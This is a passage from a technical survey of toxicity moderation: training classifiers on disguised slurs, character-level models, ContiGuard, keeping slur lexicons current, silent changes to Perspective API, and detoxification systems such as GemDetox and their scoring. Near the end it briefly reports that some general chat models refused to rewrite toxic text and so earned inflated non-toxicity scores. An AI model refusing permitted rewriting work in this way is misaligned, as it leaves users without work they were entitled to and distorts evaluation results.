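The researchers then trained Charformer and mT5-small on comments with 30% of the letters disguised. On disguised comments, Charformer reached an AUC of 86.0 out of 100, matching its earlier score on plain text. mT5-small, an ordinary token-based model, reached 84.5, about two points below its own score on plain text. Training on disguises therefore brought it within 1.5 points of the character-level Charformer. The training and test comments had the same kind of disguise, and the program altered letters throughout each comment instead of targeting the insults.

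Charformer also learned emoji well. After further training on the *Hatemoji* examples, it classified 90.0% of HatemojiCheck correctly, compared with 86.0% for mT5-small. But the multilingual BERT, whose vocabulary Jigsaw had built from online comments, did slightly better than Charformer on plain English comments sent to Perspective (an AUC of 98.2 against 97.7).

The computing demands were manageable. In a load test, the smaller of two Charformer models handled 1,000 requests a second on one specialised chip, with a median response time of 45 milliseconds. The larger model, which Jigsaw deployed, took about 200 milliseconds.

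### Training an ordinary model on disguised examples

A developer can keep an existing token-based classifier and add disguised examples to its training data. A program respells words in some of the labelled messages, and the classifier trains on both the original and respelled versions. The program should respell harmless messages as well as abusive ones. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat odd spelling as abuse, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did after training on ten disguised Chinese examples.

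The improvement may not extend to disguises that were missing from the training data. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a BERT spam filter trained on some kinds of disguise and tested on others. It transferred well to similar disguises but poorly to different ones. Training on other disguises raised its accuracy on messages with look-alike letters from 41.3% to 79.7%, still 19.8 points below the same model trained on every kind. A developer can check for this weakness by leaving one whole family of disguises out of training and reporting recall on it separately.

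Training on altered text can also reduce accuracy on ordinary messages. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained toxicity classifiers on one altered example, designed to fool them, for every three ordinary ones. On Jigsaw's comments, accuracy on unaltered text fell by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. The Korean detector trained on KOTOX showed no such loss. A developer can check for this by comparing false positives on ordinary messages before and after the extra training.

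Normalisation can still help a classifier that was trained on disguised text. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, was trained on text with look-alike letters, digits used as letters and other alterations. Six kinds of disguise still lowered its average score from 0.496 to 0.405, and restoring the text before classification recovered about three quarters of the loss. The recovery would probably be smaller on disguises written by real users, because the restoration rules reversed alterations that Baszta's developers had made themselves.

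If a site uses both methods, it should normalise incoming messages but leave the training data as people wrote it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text, found that normalising the training data removes the disguised examples the model could have learned from. The normalisation rules will miss some disguises in incoming messages, and a model trained on the raw text has a better chance of recognising them.

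### ContiGuard and disguises that keep changing

A site could retrain its classifier whenever users invent a new disguise, but training only on the latest one may erase what the classifier learned about earlier ones. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds three components to a BERT classifier to help it learn new disguises in sequence while retaining the old ones.

First, a large language model writes a note on each message, giving its probable meaning and any clues that it is toxic. For "id10t", the note might contain the word "idiot", which gives the classifier something in common with examples of "iiiddioott". The classifier converts the message and the note into lists of numbers, x and a, and combines them as

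f = (x + w·a) / (1 + w).

The weight w depends on how much the two lists differ. It lies between 0 and 1, so the note never counts for more than the message.

Second, the classifier learns during training which features (numbers in the combined list) are useful and which are distracting. If a feature pushes the scores for "toxic" and "harmless" in the same direction, it does little to tell the two apart, so training makes the classifier treat it as neutral.

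Third, ContiGuard stores a few representative messages from each earlier disguise and mixes them into later training. It also penalises the classifier if its internal representation of those messages moves away from the previous version's.

The researchers built a test by altering Jigsaw's comments in nine ways. Seven of the alterations change words, for instance by inserting symbols, masking letters or using abbreviations. The other two add distracting words or a fake expert's introduction. BERT models trained on a single alteration did well on that one but no better than guessing on many of the others. The table gives average accuracy across all nine alterations. Models that learn the alterations in sequence were measured after they had finished training.

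| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 64.7% |
| BERT, trained on each alteration in turn | 78.3% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| BERT, trained on all nine together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

The researchers kept altered messages that had already fooled detectors such as Llama 3, so Perspective's score is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary disguises. Removing the notes lowered ContiGuard's accuracy by 4.5 points, to below that of the BERT model trained on everything together. That model needed only about 23,000 examples, so a site that still has its old training data could retrain on all of it and come within a point of ContiGuard. ContiGuard makes sense if the site has had to delete old messages or lacks the resources to retrain fully.

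Once trained, ContiGuard can run without the language model, processing about 220 messages a second. This saves money, but the detector can again forget disguises it learned earlier. In one example, the version without notes detected a swear word written with look-alike characters, then missed the same message after training on inserted symbols.

ContiGuard also beat Perspective's result on the human-written disguises in *NoisyHate*, though that test cannot show how many false alarms the improvement would cost.

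### Whether character-level detection still earns its cost

In most recent comparisons, byte-level models tolerate spelling errors better than token-based models of similar size. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) introduced a language model that groups bytes into longer units. On a test of everyday reasoning with altered text, this model scored 8 points higher on average than a token-based model trained on the same data. It also beat Llama 3.1, which was trained on far more data.

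Models with this advantage can do worse on clean text. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level programming model solved 26.2% of unaltered problems, compared with 32.9% for its token-based counterpart. On altered versions of the problems, the byte-level model solved 18.7% and the token-based model 14.9%. Much of that lead came from changes to spacing and indentation, which matter less in chat. Neither comparison involved toxicity detection.

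Large token-based models also need this help less. Tao and colleagues found that character errors degrade them more gradually than the smaller models often used for search and classification. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) found the same pattern in noisy Bangla. Its best classifier on clean text lost 14.6 points on noisy text, while generative language models were more stable. The rest of a message can also make up for disguised words. When researchers replaced half of the main words in Chinese chats with pinyin, the F1 of the detector in *Calling the Bluff* (2026) fell by only 0.2%. The researchers did not target insults, so a writer who disguised only the insult might lower the F1 more.

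Developers no longer have to train a large byte-level model from scratch. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted an existing 7-billion-parameter model using less than 1% of a typical training budget. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model, with a focus on Chinese. That model does not group bytes, so it has to process the full, longer byte sequence. But leading language models still used tokens when *Bolmo* appeared, and there is little reason to convert one just for moderation, because most can already work out a respelled English word. Many of their remaining errors concern meaning, such as the coded sense of "accountant", which reading the word letter by letter does not reveal.

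Character-level detection is easier to justify in a small classifier that has to check every message quickly. The smaller of Jigsaw's two Charformer models had 102 million parameters, fewer than mT5-small, and handled disguised words better. Jigsaw deployed the larger model in Perspective, which closes this month, so a developer would have to train such a classifier from CANINE, ByT5 or the published Charformer code. An English-language site could reasonably start with the simpler combination of normalisation and disguised training examples, then test whether a byte-level classifier catches more at the same false positive rate.

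A site can also run the byte-level classifier only on messages that contain a word missing from its dictionary. If 5% of messages do and the byte-level classifier needs four times as much computation per message as the ordinary one, running both on those messages raises total computation by 20%. This would work for "id\*ot", but not for Chinese sound-alikes, whose characters are all in the dictionary.

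## Keeping a word list up to date

Somebody has to supply the hidden meaning of a code word such as "accountant", and a lexicon is a convenient place to store it. Sites can also give the lexicon to a classifier as an extra input or include it in a language model's prompt as a glossary. But lexicons go out of date because people coin new insults, stop using others and give existing words new meanings.

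Dynamic lexicon updating means regularly finding, checking, adding and retiring entries. One round has seven steps:

1. Find words whose use has jumped.
2. Find words that people use in the same way as known slurs.
3. Have a language model propose a meaning for each candidate.
4. Ask people from the community to decide whether it belongs on the list.
5. Test the entry on past messages.
6. Release the new list with a version number.
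7. Review each entry on a set date and retire those that no longer fit.

"Snowflake" can illustrate the cycle. It ordinarily means an ice crystal, but it is also an insult for someone the speaker considers too easily offended. The forum and figures in this example are invented.

### Finding candidates

Suppose that forum members wrote 2 million words in September, including "snowflake" 6 times, and 2 million in October, including "snowflake" 180 times. The rate rose from 3 to 90 uses per million words:

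jump = new rate / old rate = 90 / 3 = 30

A newly coined word has an old rate of zero, which makes the ratio undefined. Adding 1 to both rates solves this. "Snowflake" then scores 91/4, or about 23. A new word with 2 uses per million scores only 3, so a few typing errors won't top the list.

Even a thirtyfold rise in a word's use may only reflect a news event, such as an early snowfall. The forum can check whether the rate stays high once the news has passed. It can also check how many people used the word, because if four accounts wrote most of the 180 uses, the cause may be a single quarrel.

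The jump measure also misses code words made from common words. If "accountant" rises from 100 to 120 uses per million because some people have started using it as code, the ratio is only 1.2. The second step looks at the company a word keeps instead of its frequency. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, arranged so that words with similar surroundings have similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, u and v:

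cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real lists have a hundred numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "idiot" is (3, 1) and "blizzard" is (1, 3), their similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. If "snowflake" is (2, 2), its similarity to each is 0.89. Simple embeddings give a word one list for all its meanings, so "snowflake" ends up between the insults and the weather words. The high score makes it a candidate for the word list, but someone still has to read the messages to see how it is used.

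Software that searches for code words makes many bad suggestions. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested several systems by giving each a collection of posts and a fifth of the known political code words in it, then counting how many of the rest the system found. With simple word embeddings, at most 5.5% of the suggestions were correct. The researchers' own system, EarShot, looks for posts that resemble those containing known code words and has a language model list any code words in them. On Reddit posts that all contained a code word, it found 56% of the remaining terms, and 20% of its suggestions were correct. On 7 million tweets, most of them harmless, one version found 60% of the terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. A more cautious version found only 1.5% of the terms, and 10% of its suggestions were correct.

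These figures somewhat understate the systems' accuracy, because a genuine code word counted as an error if it was missing from the reference list. The language models were also small, and current ones should do better. The newest terms were among the hardest to find, which is more worrying for keeping a list current. The systems mostly returned older, better-known terms and missed "jogger", a racist code word from 2020. None found the emoji codes.

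### From candidate to entry

The forum can show a language model some recent messages containing "snowflake" and ask what the word means, whom it targets and when it is harmless. The answer is a draft and may be wrong. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), the highest F1 was 88.3 for recognising that a sentence contained a code word, but 73.5 for defining the word.

Models also give different answers when asked again. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built a lexicon of words that have become insults over time. They had two Gemini 3 models pick out such words from 522 candidates, ten times each. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their choices on average. The researchers kept the 23 words that both models had chosen at least once, then removed four by hand, including "troll" and "stan". The remaining 19 words, including "snowflake", have 73 neutral senses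 and 44 derogatory ones. A site should therefore ask a model several times and have people review the combined suggestions.

The people who decide whether a word belongs on the list should know how the community uses it. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in August 2022, regional teams collect and assess at least 50 posts containing a term, and policy teams then review the evidence. Meta keeps separate lists for regions and communities because a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another that shares its language. Its guidance also permits some uses of slurs, such as condemning them or applying them to oneself.

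The forum's entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Spelling variants | snowflake, snowflakes, sn0wflake, the snowflake emoji |
| Sense | Insult for someone considered too easily offended |
| Region | Political discussion in the US and Britain |
| Severity | Mild |
| Harmless uses | Weather, crafts, company names, quoting the insult |
| Source | Two moderators' reports and 50 labelled messages |
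| Decision | Approved by three of four community reviewers |
| Dates | Added 5 December 2026, review due June 2027 |
| Version | 41 |

Before releasing the entry, the forum runs it on past messages, including some from the previous winter. For example, "snowflake" might match 400 messages, of which reviewers label 50 at random. If 20 of the 50 are abusive, deleting every match would remove three harmless messages for every two abusive ones. A narrower entry, "you snowflake", might be abusive in 46 of 50 matches, or 92%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 81% to 97%. The forum could hold messages containing "you snowflake" for a moderator and send other messages containing "snowflake" to a language model.

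The forum should record which version of the list produced each moderation decision. If version 41 turns out to contain a bad entry, the forum can find the affected messages and restore them. A retired entry should stop matching but stay in the file with the reason it was retired. Otherwise, someone may add it again.

### Mistaken and outdated entries

Moderators who follow a word list faithfully will repeat its mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023) describes one such mistake at Meta, whose moderation decisions the Board reviews. In February 2023, a former member of Turkey's parliament confronted the mayor of Istanbul in a city damaged by earthquakes and called him an "İngiliz uşağı", or "servant of the British". Three news outlets posted videos of the confrontation. Meta removed all three, which by then had more than 1.1 million views, because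 the phrase was on its slur list for Turkey.

The phrase accuses someone of serving foreign interests. Turks have used it as political criticism since Ottoman times, and the Board found that it does not attack anyone for a protected characteristic such as nationality. The phrase had been on the list since at least 2021, but Meta had no record of when or why it was added. Extra human review did not help much. Six of the eight initial reviews judged the posts to be violations, because the moderators were applying the list and had no way to report that it was wrong.

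Meta restored the posts in March 2023, after the Board took up the cases. In April, during its annual audit, Meta removed the phrase from its slur list, along with similar phrases about servants of other nations. It also used the audit to test a new two-step procedure. Staff first examine a term's history and use. If it still qualifies as a slur, they measure how much of a sample falls under the permitted uses.

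A later case suggests that yearly audits are too infrequent, or not thorough enough. Meta listed the Kenyan term "tugeges" in January 2024 as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people. It removed the term in July 2025, after questions from the Oversight Board. If Meta kept to its schedule of auditing each January, the term remained on the list after at least one audit.

Sites that borrow a list depend on someone else to maintain it. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, took down its online glossary of extremism in 2025. It said a growing number of its more than 1,000 entries were outdated and people had deliberately misrepresented other entries. JTA's *ADL deletes glossary of extremism and hate amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025) reports that the removal came a day after Elon Musk called the organisation a "hate group". A site that uses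 an outside list should keep a dated copy and check the entries itself.

### The adaptive framework of 2025

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, automated the search for candidates and measured whether a longer lexicon improves classifiers. They merged six published lexicons and cleaned the result, leaving 749 English seed words. They removed "India", which Hatebase lists as a slur and which would have led the search to suggest the names of other countries.

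The researchers then looked for words whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to a seed word. People checked every suggestion and rejected 36%. BERT embeddings produced the longest list, 1,433 words including the seeds. If the 36% rejection rate applied to that list, people checked about 1,070 suggestions to add 684 words.

Six BERT-based classifiers received the lexicon as extra inputs, one for each word, set to 1 if the word appeared in the message and 0 if not. The table covers the four classifiers that were most accurate without a lexicon and averages their accuracy over six test sets.

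| Classifier | No lexicon | 749 seed words | 1,433 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.2% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Detoxify | 84.2% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| HurtBERT | 81.0% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 82.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |

The seed words raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, and the new words added only another 0.8. A lexicon also helped the other two classifiers, both plain BERT models. The new words made a bigger difference to a random forest, a simpler classifier that relied more on the lexicon. Its accuracy rose from 79% with the seed words to 85% with the longer list, and its recall on hateful posts rose from 74% to 93%.

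All six test sets were existing research collections, so the experiment can't show how well the updated lexicon handles slang that appears later. Measuring that would require freezing the lexicon on one date and testing it on messages written afterwards.

Ali and colleagues also ran their system on 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663, of which 65 had got past a commercial moderation service. Most of the 65 contained newly added words, and the researchers present them as successes. One of the tweets was "typical sigma behavior". Mehta and Giunchiglia found that "sigma" has also been used to praise gaming skill, so this may well have been a false alarm. The framework includes a manual check, but the researchers do not describe the checkers as members of the communities that use the words. The framework also only adds words, and the researchers leave removing old ones to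 future work.

### A weekly update for fan slang

Some communities change their vocabulary too fast for an annual audit. The appendix to *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* outlines weekly updates to a list of toxic terms used by fans of romance games. Software would collect frequent new words from the fans' forums, a language model would judge whether each was toxic in context, and people would review the candidates. The list would start with about 320 Chinese and 85 English toxic terms that the researchers found in their data but not in standard lexicons.

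The researchers did not test this pipeline. They expect it to reduce missed posts when combined with tools for abbreviations, sound-alikes and emoji, but do not report how many good candidates it would find each week or how long the reviews would take. A search for new words would also miss old words with new meanings. One of the study's examples is Yaozu, an ordinary man's name that fans use to mock childish men.

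Even a weekly update can be too slow. In August 2024, a rapper's song mocking otome players raised the share of toxic posts in Weibo's general otome community from 22% to 37% within 72 hours. A site needs a faster way to add terms in an emergency, perhaps as temporary entries that send matching messages to moderators and expire after two weeks unless reviewers confirm them.

### Campaigns and dialect

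People can try to get harmless words onto a list. In 2016, users of 4chan's /pol/ board ran "Operation Google", replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, like "Google" and "Skype", to corrupt Google's toxicity detection. Word embeddings can expose such a campaign, as Ali and colleagues argue, because the substitutes appear in the same contexts as slurs. But a system that automatically blocked every word found this way would ban "Google", as the campaigners wanted. Testing each proposed entry on past messages would prevent this, since nearly all earlier uses of "Google" were harmless. The forum could also require evidence from many unconnected accounts with long posting histories before adding a word.

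A dialect can cause the same kind of error without any campaign, since its friendly words may appear in contexts similar to those of slurs. Ali and colleagues' examples of deliberate misspelling include the form of the n-word that many African Americans use among themselves. One example, a tweet, jokes about someone's unwanted haircut. A system that treats such spellings as evasion and adds them to the lexicon will flag ordinary conversation. Sasse and colleagues warn that their system could disproportionately pick out the language of minority communities or expose coded language that protects activists, and they recommend that people review its output.

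The entry for a reclaimed slur should list the reclaimed use among the word's harmless uses. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) concerns five posts that the Oversight Board ruled on in June. In one, a transgender drag queen in Greece uses a Greek slur for gay men as an empowering description of themselves. Reviewers should test an entry on uses like this before release and count its false alarms separately for each dialect.

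### Silent changes

When the operator of a detector changes it without notice, users may wrongly conclude that people's behaviour has changed. The best-documented example involves a classifier, Perspective API, but an unannounced edit to a word list would have the same effect. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The published scores dated from before September 2020, and the new ones from February 2023.

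On the same prompts, the later version of Perspective changed about 10,000 labels from toxic to harmless and 232 from harmless to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but their table shows a fall of 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The later version may have been better, with fewer false alarms, but the comparison can't establish that because nobody relabelled the prompts by hand.

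The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had stored toxicity results for 37 models, some scored with earlier versions of Perspective. Rescoring the models' saved output changed the main toxicity figure for 13 of them and moved 24 to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although the benchmark had been running for only about six months. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had reason to retrain Perspective as slurs and coded language changed, but criticise the lack of version numbers.

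Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. A site can do the same with each release of its lexicon. If the share of control messages flagged goes from 12% to 15%, the new entries caused the rise. If it stays at 12% while flags on the live site increase, people are writing more messages that match the list. The release notes should name every entry added, changed or retired, though a public version may need to omit details that would help people evade the filter.

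### Signs that a list has fallen behind

A drop in the number of flags is ambiguous, because it can mean that people are less abusive or that they have switched to words the list lacks. Other signs are more informative:

- User reports increasingly concern messages that the detector passed, and the same unlisted words keep appearing in them.
- Recall is lower on a random sample of this month's messages than on last year's, when people label both samples under the same rules.
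- Moderators overturn more of the flags that a particular entry causes, which suggests that the word's meaning has changed.
- Many entries have matched nothing abusive for a year.

The second check needs the same labelling rules as the first, because the effect of different rules can be mistaken for ageing. Ali and colleagues found that classifiers with 90% accuracy on their original data reached only 76% on another collection of tweets. They attribute the drop to changes in language, but different labelling is at least as likely an explanation, because the other collection was labelled under a different scheme and dates from 2016 and 2017, about the time the classifiers appeared.

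Commercial services can also fall behind. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested detectors on hatred related to six recent topics, including mask-wearing and the war in Ukraine, and found that several services had low recall on some topics. Buyers can check for this by replacing a familiar insult in a message with a newer synonym and seeing whether the result changes. *Hatevolution* (2025) used a related method to test how well 20 language models handle new words.

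A site can also directly measure how long it takes to add abusive terms to its list. For each new entry, it searches past messages for the first abusive use and counts the days from then until the entry's release. If the typical delay grows from three weeks to nine, abusive terms are appearing faster than reviewers can list them, and the site needs more reviewers or fewer poor candidate terms for them to check.

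## Rewriting toxic text when the offensive word is masked or regional

Detoxification software must find an offensive word before replacing it, so masked and regional words cause the same problems as in toxicity detection. The software also changes what people wrote, and if it misinterprets a message, it can add an insult where there was none.

### How a missed word survives every step

Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, divide the task into four steps in the instructions to their language model:

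1. Find the toxic parts of the sentence.
2. Work out what the whole sentence means.
3. Rewrite it in neutral words.
4. Check that the result is not toxic.

Given "You're late again, you idiot", the software finds "idiot", keeps the complaint about lateness and returns "You're late again". If the last word is instead "numpty", a mild Scottish insult that the software doesn't recognise, the detection step finds nothing toxic. The next step treats "numpty" as part of the meaning to preserve, perhaps as a nickname, so the rewriting step copies it. The final check is little help if the same model does it, since it will probably miss the word again.

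Older methods have the same weakness. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021) compared several in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*. The simplest deletes every word on a list, but they point out that such a list misses new insults and forms with an added prefix or suffix. Another, condBERT, learns a toxicity weight for each word from labelled comments, removes the words with high weights and uses BERT to fill the gaps with milder ones. It has no basis for removing a disguised spelling that never appeared in those comments.

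### GemDetox and the 2025 competition

Dang and D'Elia built their system, GemDetox, for TextDetox 2025, a competition to rewrite 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. The organisers' paper, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025), describes the rules and data. For nine languages, the organisers supplied 400 training pairs, each a toxic sentence and a neutral rewrite. The other six, including Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), had none.

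GemDetox is a version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model further trained on these pairs, machine translations of them and some of its own rewrites. The model receives each sentence with three similar examples and a note of any words that match the competition's lexicon. The table gives average joint scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine fluency, similarity of meaning and lack of toxicity.

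| Method | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without |
|---|---|---|
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| mT0, a detoxification model from 2024 | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4 | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Copying the sentence unchanged | 0.475 | 0.482 |

GemDetox came first in both groups, but copying the text unchanged (bottom row) scores nearly 0.5. Deleting listed words adds only 0.06 to that in the first group and 0.03 in the second. In Amharic, GemDetox scored 0.446, less than the 0.461 for copying. Dang and D'Elia found that about 30% of the Amharic rewrites they sampled were ungrammatical or meaningless.

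How much deleting offensive words helps depends on the list. The Amharic, Japanese and Hinglish lists have between 209 and 328 entries, and deleting those words improved on copying by at most 0.006. The Hindi list has only 133 entries, but deleting those words improved on copying by 0.063, so a short list can still be useful if it contains the words people use.

GemDetox's lead over mT0 in the first group is also small. According to the organisers, mT0 was one of the best systems of the 2024 competition and had already been trained to detoxify text in those nine languages, although Dang and D'Elia describe it as not fine-tuned.

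The scores may also overstate how well GemDetox would work on a live site. Dang and D'Elia describe generating three rewrites of each sentence and keeping the one with the highest joint score, which they calculated using a human-written reference. A live site would have no such reference, so it would need another way to choose. The organisers released only the toxic half of the test pairs in the six new languages, and the paper does not explain which references GemDetox used for those languages.

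### What GemDetox missed in Hinglish and Spanish

Dang and D'Elia read 150 randomly chosen rewrites in each language. In Hinglish, 10 of the 150 (6.7%, 95% Wilson interval about 4% to 12%) kept toxic language from a sentence that had contained several toxic elements. Because the 6.7% is a share of all the sampled rewrites, the failure rate among sentences with several toxic elements must be at least as high.

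The paper suggests that mixed scripts and switching between languages cause these errors, but all five of its examples are entirely in Latin letters. One contains "BC", an abbreviation of a common Hindi obscenity, and GemDetox returned the sentence unchanged. In another example, GemDetox removed three insults but kept a threat of sexual violence, changing its target from the recipient's sister to the recipient's mother.

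One Spanish sentence shows three different outcomes. In it, the writer jokes about a dog who took her soft toy just as the writer had got up to play.

| Original | Meaning | GemDetox's version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi perra | My dog | Mi novia | My girlfriend |
| vale pico | is worthless (vulgar) | vale pico | is worthless (vulgar) |
| Küyén de mrda | damn Küyén (vulgar) | Que asco | How disgusting |

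GemDetox handled the masked word best. It removed "mrda", which is "mierda" ("shit") without two of its vowels, but it also removed the dog's name, evidently Küyén. It left "vale pico" unchanged. Both words are ordinary in standard Spanish, where "vale" means "is worth" and "pico" can mean "beak" or "peak", so there is no odd spelling to restore. It also replaced "perra", which means a female dog but is also an insult for a woman. This turned a mock complaint about a pet into a vulgar insult to a girlfriend, which is more hurtful than the original.

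The paper places "vale pico" in South America, especially Argentina, but its other example suggests Chile, because the writer is complaining about slow paperwork at "Udec", apparently the University of Concepción. A lexicon entry that lists the wrong region will go to the wrong reviewers. In the "Udec" sentence, GemDetox also removed two other regional swear words, so it evidently recognised some of the writer's dialect, but it changed the harmless "ene", local slang for "a lot", to the standard "mucho".

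Dang and D'Elia offer limited evidence for their claim that GemDetox "systematically" failed to detect "vale pico". They print two sentences containing the phrase, and they say in a footnote that their sampling found only one error of this kind in Spanish and one in Chinese. A test with fifty sentences containing the phrase could show how often the system misses it.

### How the score can reward a copied insult

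For each sentence, the joint score is

J = fluency × similarity × non-toxicity,

and a system's overall score is the average over all sentences. Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Fluency comes from xCOMET, a model designed to judge translations. Similarity compares the rewrite with both the original and the reference:

similarity = 0.4 × cos(original, rewrite) + 0.6 × cos(reference, rewrite).

Here cos is the cosine similarity between whole sentences instead of single words. The non-toxicity score comes from a classifier trained on labelled messages in the competition's languages.

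Multiplying the factors means that a very low value for one pulls down the whole score. That protects against a copied insult only if the classifier recognises it. Suppose that a copied sentence has a cosine similarity of 1 to the original and 0.85 to the reference, for a combined 0.91. A good rewrite might have 0.75 and 0.90, for a combined 0.84. With invented values for the other factors, the scores are:

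| Rewrite | Fluency | Similarity | Non-toxicity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult copied, classifier recognises it | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Insult copied, classifier misses it | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Insult reworded well | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

If the scoring classifier doesn't detect an insult, a system that copies the insult scores higher than one that removes it. Masked and regional words are the most likely to cause this, because the training data for both the rewriting model and the classifier may contain too few of them.

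The organisers adjust the non-toxicity factor in two ways, according to the overview by Dementieva and colleagues. A rewrite scores 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the original, and 1 if the classifier rates it less toxic than the reference. A copy is as toxic as the original, so it does not receive a 0, which helps explain how copying every sentence could score 0.475.

The GemDetox paper gives a different formula. If p is the classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, the non-toxicity factor is the average of p and the share of references for which p ≤ p(reference). This inequality is the wrong way round. With one reference at 0.95, a rewrite at 0.98 would get (0.98 + 0)/2 = 0.49, while a toxic one at 0.40 would get (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025), a study of these measures co-written by several of the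 organisers, instead rewards a rewrite that is at least as non-toxic as the reference. The text around the GemDetox formula also describes a penalty for rewrites more toxic than the references, so the printed inequality is probably a misprint. The organisers' published script is a better basis for reimplementing the score.

The choice of test sentences also limits what the score measures. Software helped select candidate sentences in five of the six new languages. For instance, the French and Italian teams used Perspective API scores, and the Japanese team searched for listed words. Insults that these tools did not recognise were less likely to enter the test. The Hinglish team removed emoji from its sentences, so the Hinglish scores do not measure how well systems handle emoji codes.

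Protasov and colleagues compared automatic measures with native speakers' ratings of rewrites in nine languages. Toxicity scores that compared the rewrite with the original and the reference agreed with the speakers' ratings better than the classifier's probability alone did in every language except English. The fluency measure is weaker than Dang and D'Elia claim in the GemDetox paper. They write that it correlated almost perfectly with human judgement in the organisers' experiments, but Protasov and colleagues found correlations ranging from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian.

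After the competition, the organisers rescored every entry with a language model trained on human ratings. GemDetox came second among the systems in both groups of languages, behind a different system each time. Its French rewrites scored 0.889, compared with only 0.724 for the human references. The model's training ratings did not include French, so its French scores may be unreliable. A buyer who needs to know whether regional insults remain should have local speakers read the rewrites.

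### An early test on masked words

In 2024, some dedicated detoxification models failed when a word was masked. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) introduced DetoxLLM, a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 that explains why a text is toxic before rewriting it. The researchers gave 15 texts with masked words to DetoxLLM, to a smaller model trained on the same data, and to ParaDetox, an earlier model trained on human-written rewrites. They read the rewrites and counted those that were non-toxic and kept the meaning. A separate automatic test used a toxicity classifier and 5,000 sentences with disguised words.

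| Model | Good rewrites, out of 15 | Rewrites the classifier considered non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 2 | 93.3% |
| Smaller model | 8 | 96.9% |
| DetoxLLM | 12 | 97.2% |

Fifteen texts are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% Wilson interval for DetoxLLM is 55% to 93%, which overlaps with the smaller model's 30% to 75%. ParaDetox was clearly worse than DetoxLLM in the manual test but scored within four points of it in the automatic one. The two tests used different texts, and the manual one also required the rewrite to keep the meaning. Still, we would expect this pattern if ParaDetox left masked words in place and the classifier did not detect them.

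The manual test didn't include unmasked versions of the 15 texts, so it can't show how many of the failures the masking caused. Today's large language models also recognise masked words much better than these models did.

Some general chat models of that period failed in another way, often refusing to rewrite toxic text. Toxicity classifiers score a refusal as non-toxic, so these models could reach non-toxicity scores of 100% although they had detoxified very little.

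DetoxLLM also includes a separate model that compares each rewrite with the original and warns the user if the meaning has changed. It was 82.7% accurate at distinguishing texts that people could detoxify from ones they could not. A check like this might have caught the change from "dog" to "girlfriend", but it can't catch an insult copied into the rewrite, because copying doesn't change the meaning.

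### Marking listed words and checking again

A word list can direct a rewriting model to the words it should change. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) put markers around every word in the text that appears in the competition's lexicon, and prompt the rewriting model, mT0, to pay special attention to the marked words. A classifier then scores the rewrite, and if the probability of toxicity is above 0.5, the text goes through the model again.

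The system averaged 0.612 on the joint score across all languages. The organisers' unmodified mT0 averaged about 0.63 across the 15 languages, so the markers, extra training and repeated checks did not improve the overall result. They made the English rewrites less toxic according to the classifier, with a score of 0.922 (higher is less toxic) against 0.802 for a method that translates text into English to detoxify it. But similarity fell from 0.844 to 0.604, so the rewrites also lost much of the original meaning.

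Results varied widely by language. The non-toxicity score was 0.466 in Hinglish but only 0.281 in Chinese, although the Chinese list has 3,840 entries. Sound-alike characters may have lowered the Chinese score, but Lai-Lopez and colleagues did not separate disguised insults from plain ones, and they attribute the poor results mainly to differences in sentence structure. They read the non-English rewrites in machine translation, without native speakers, so they could have missed regional insults.

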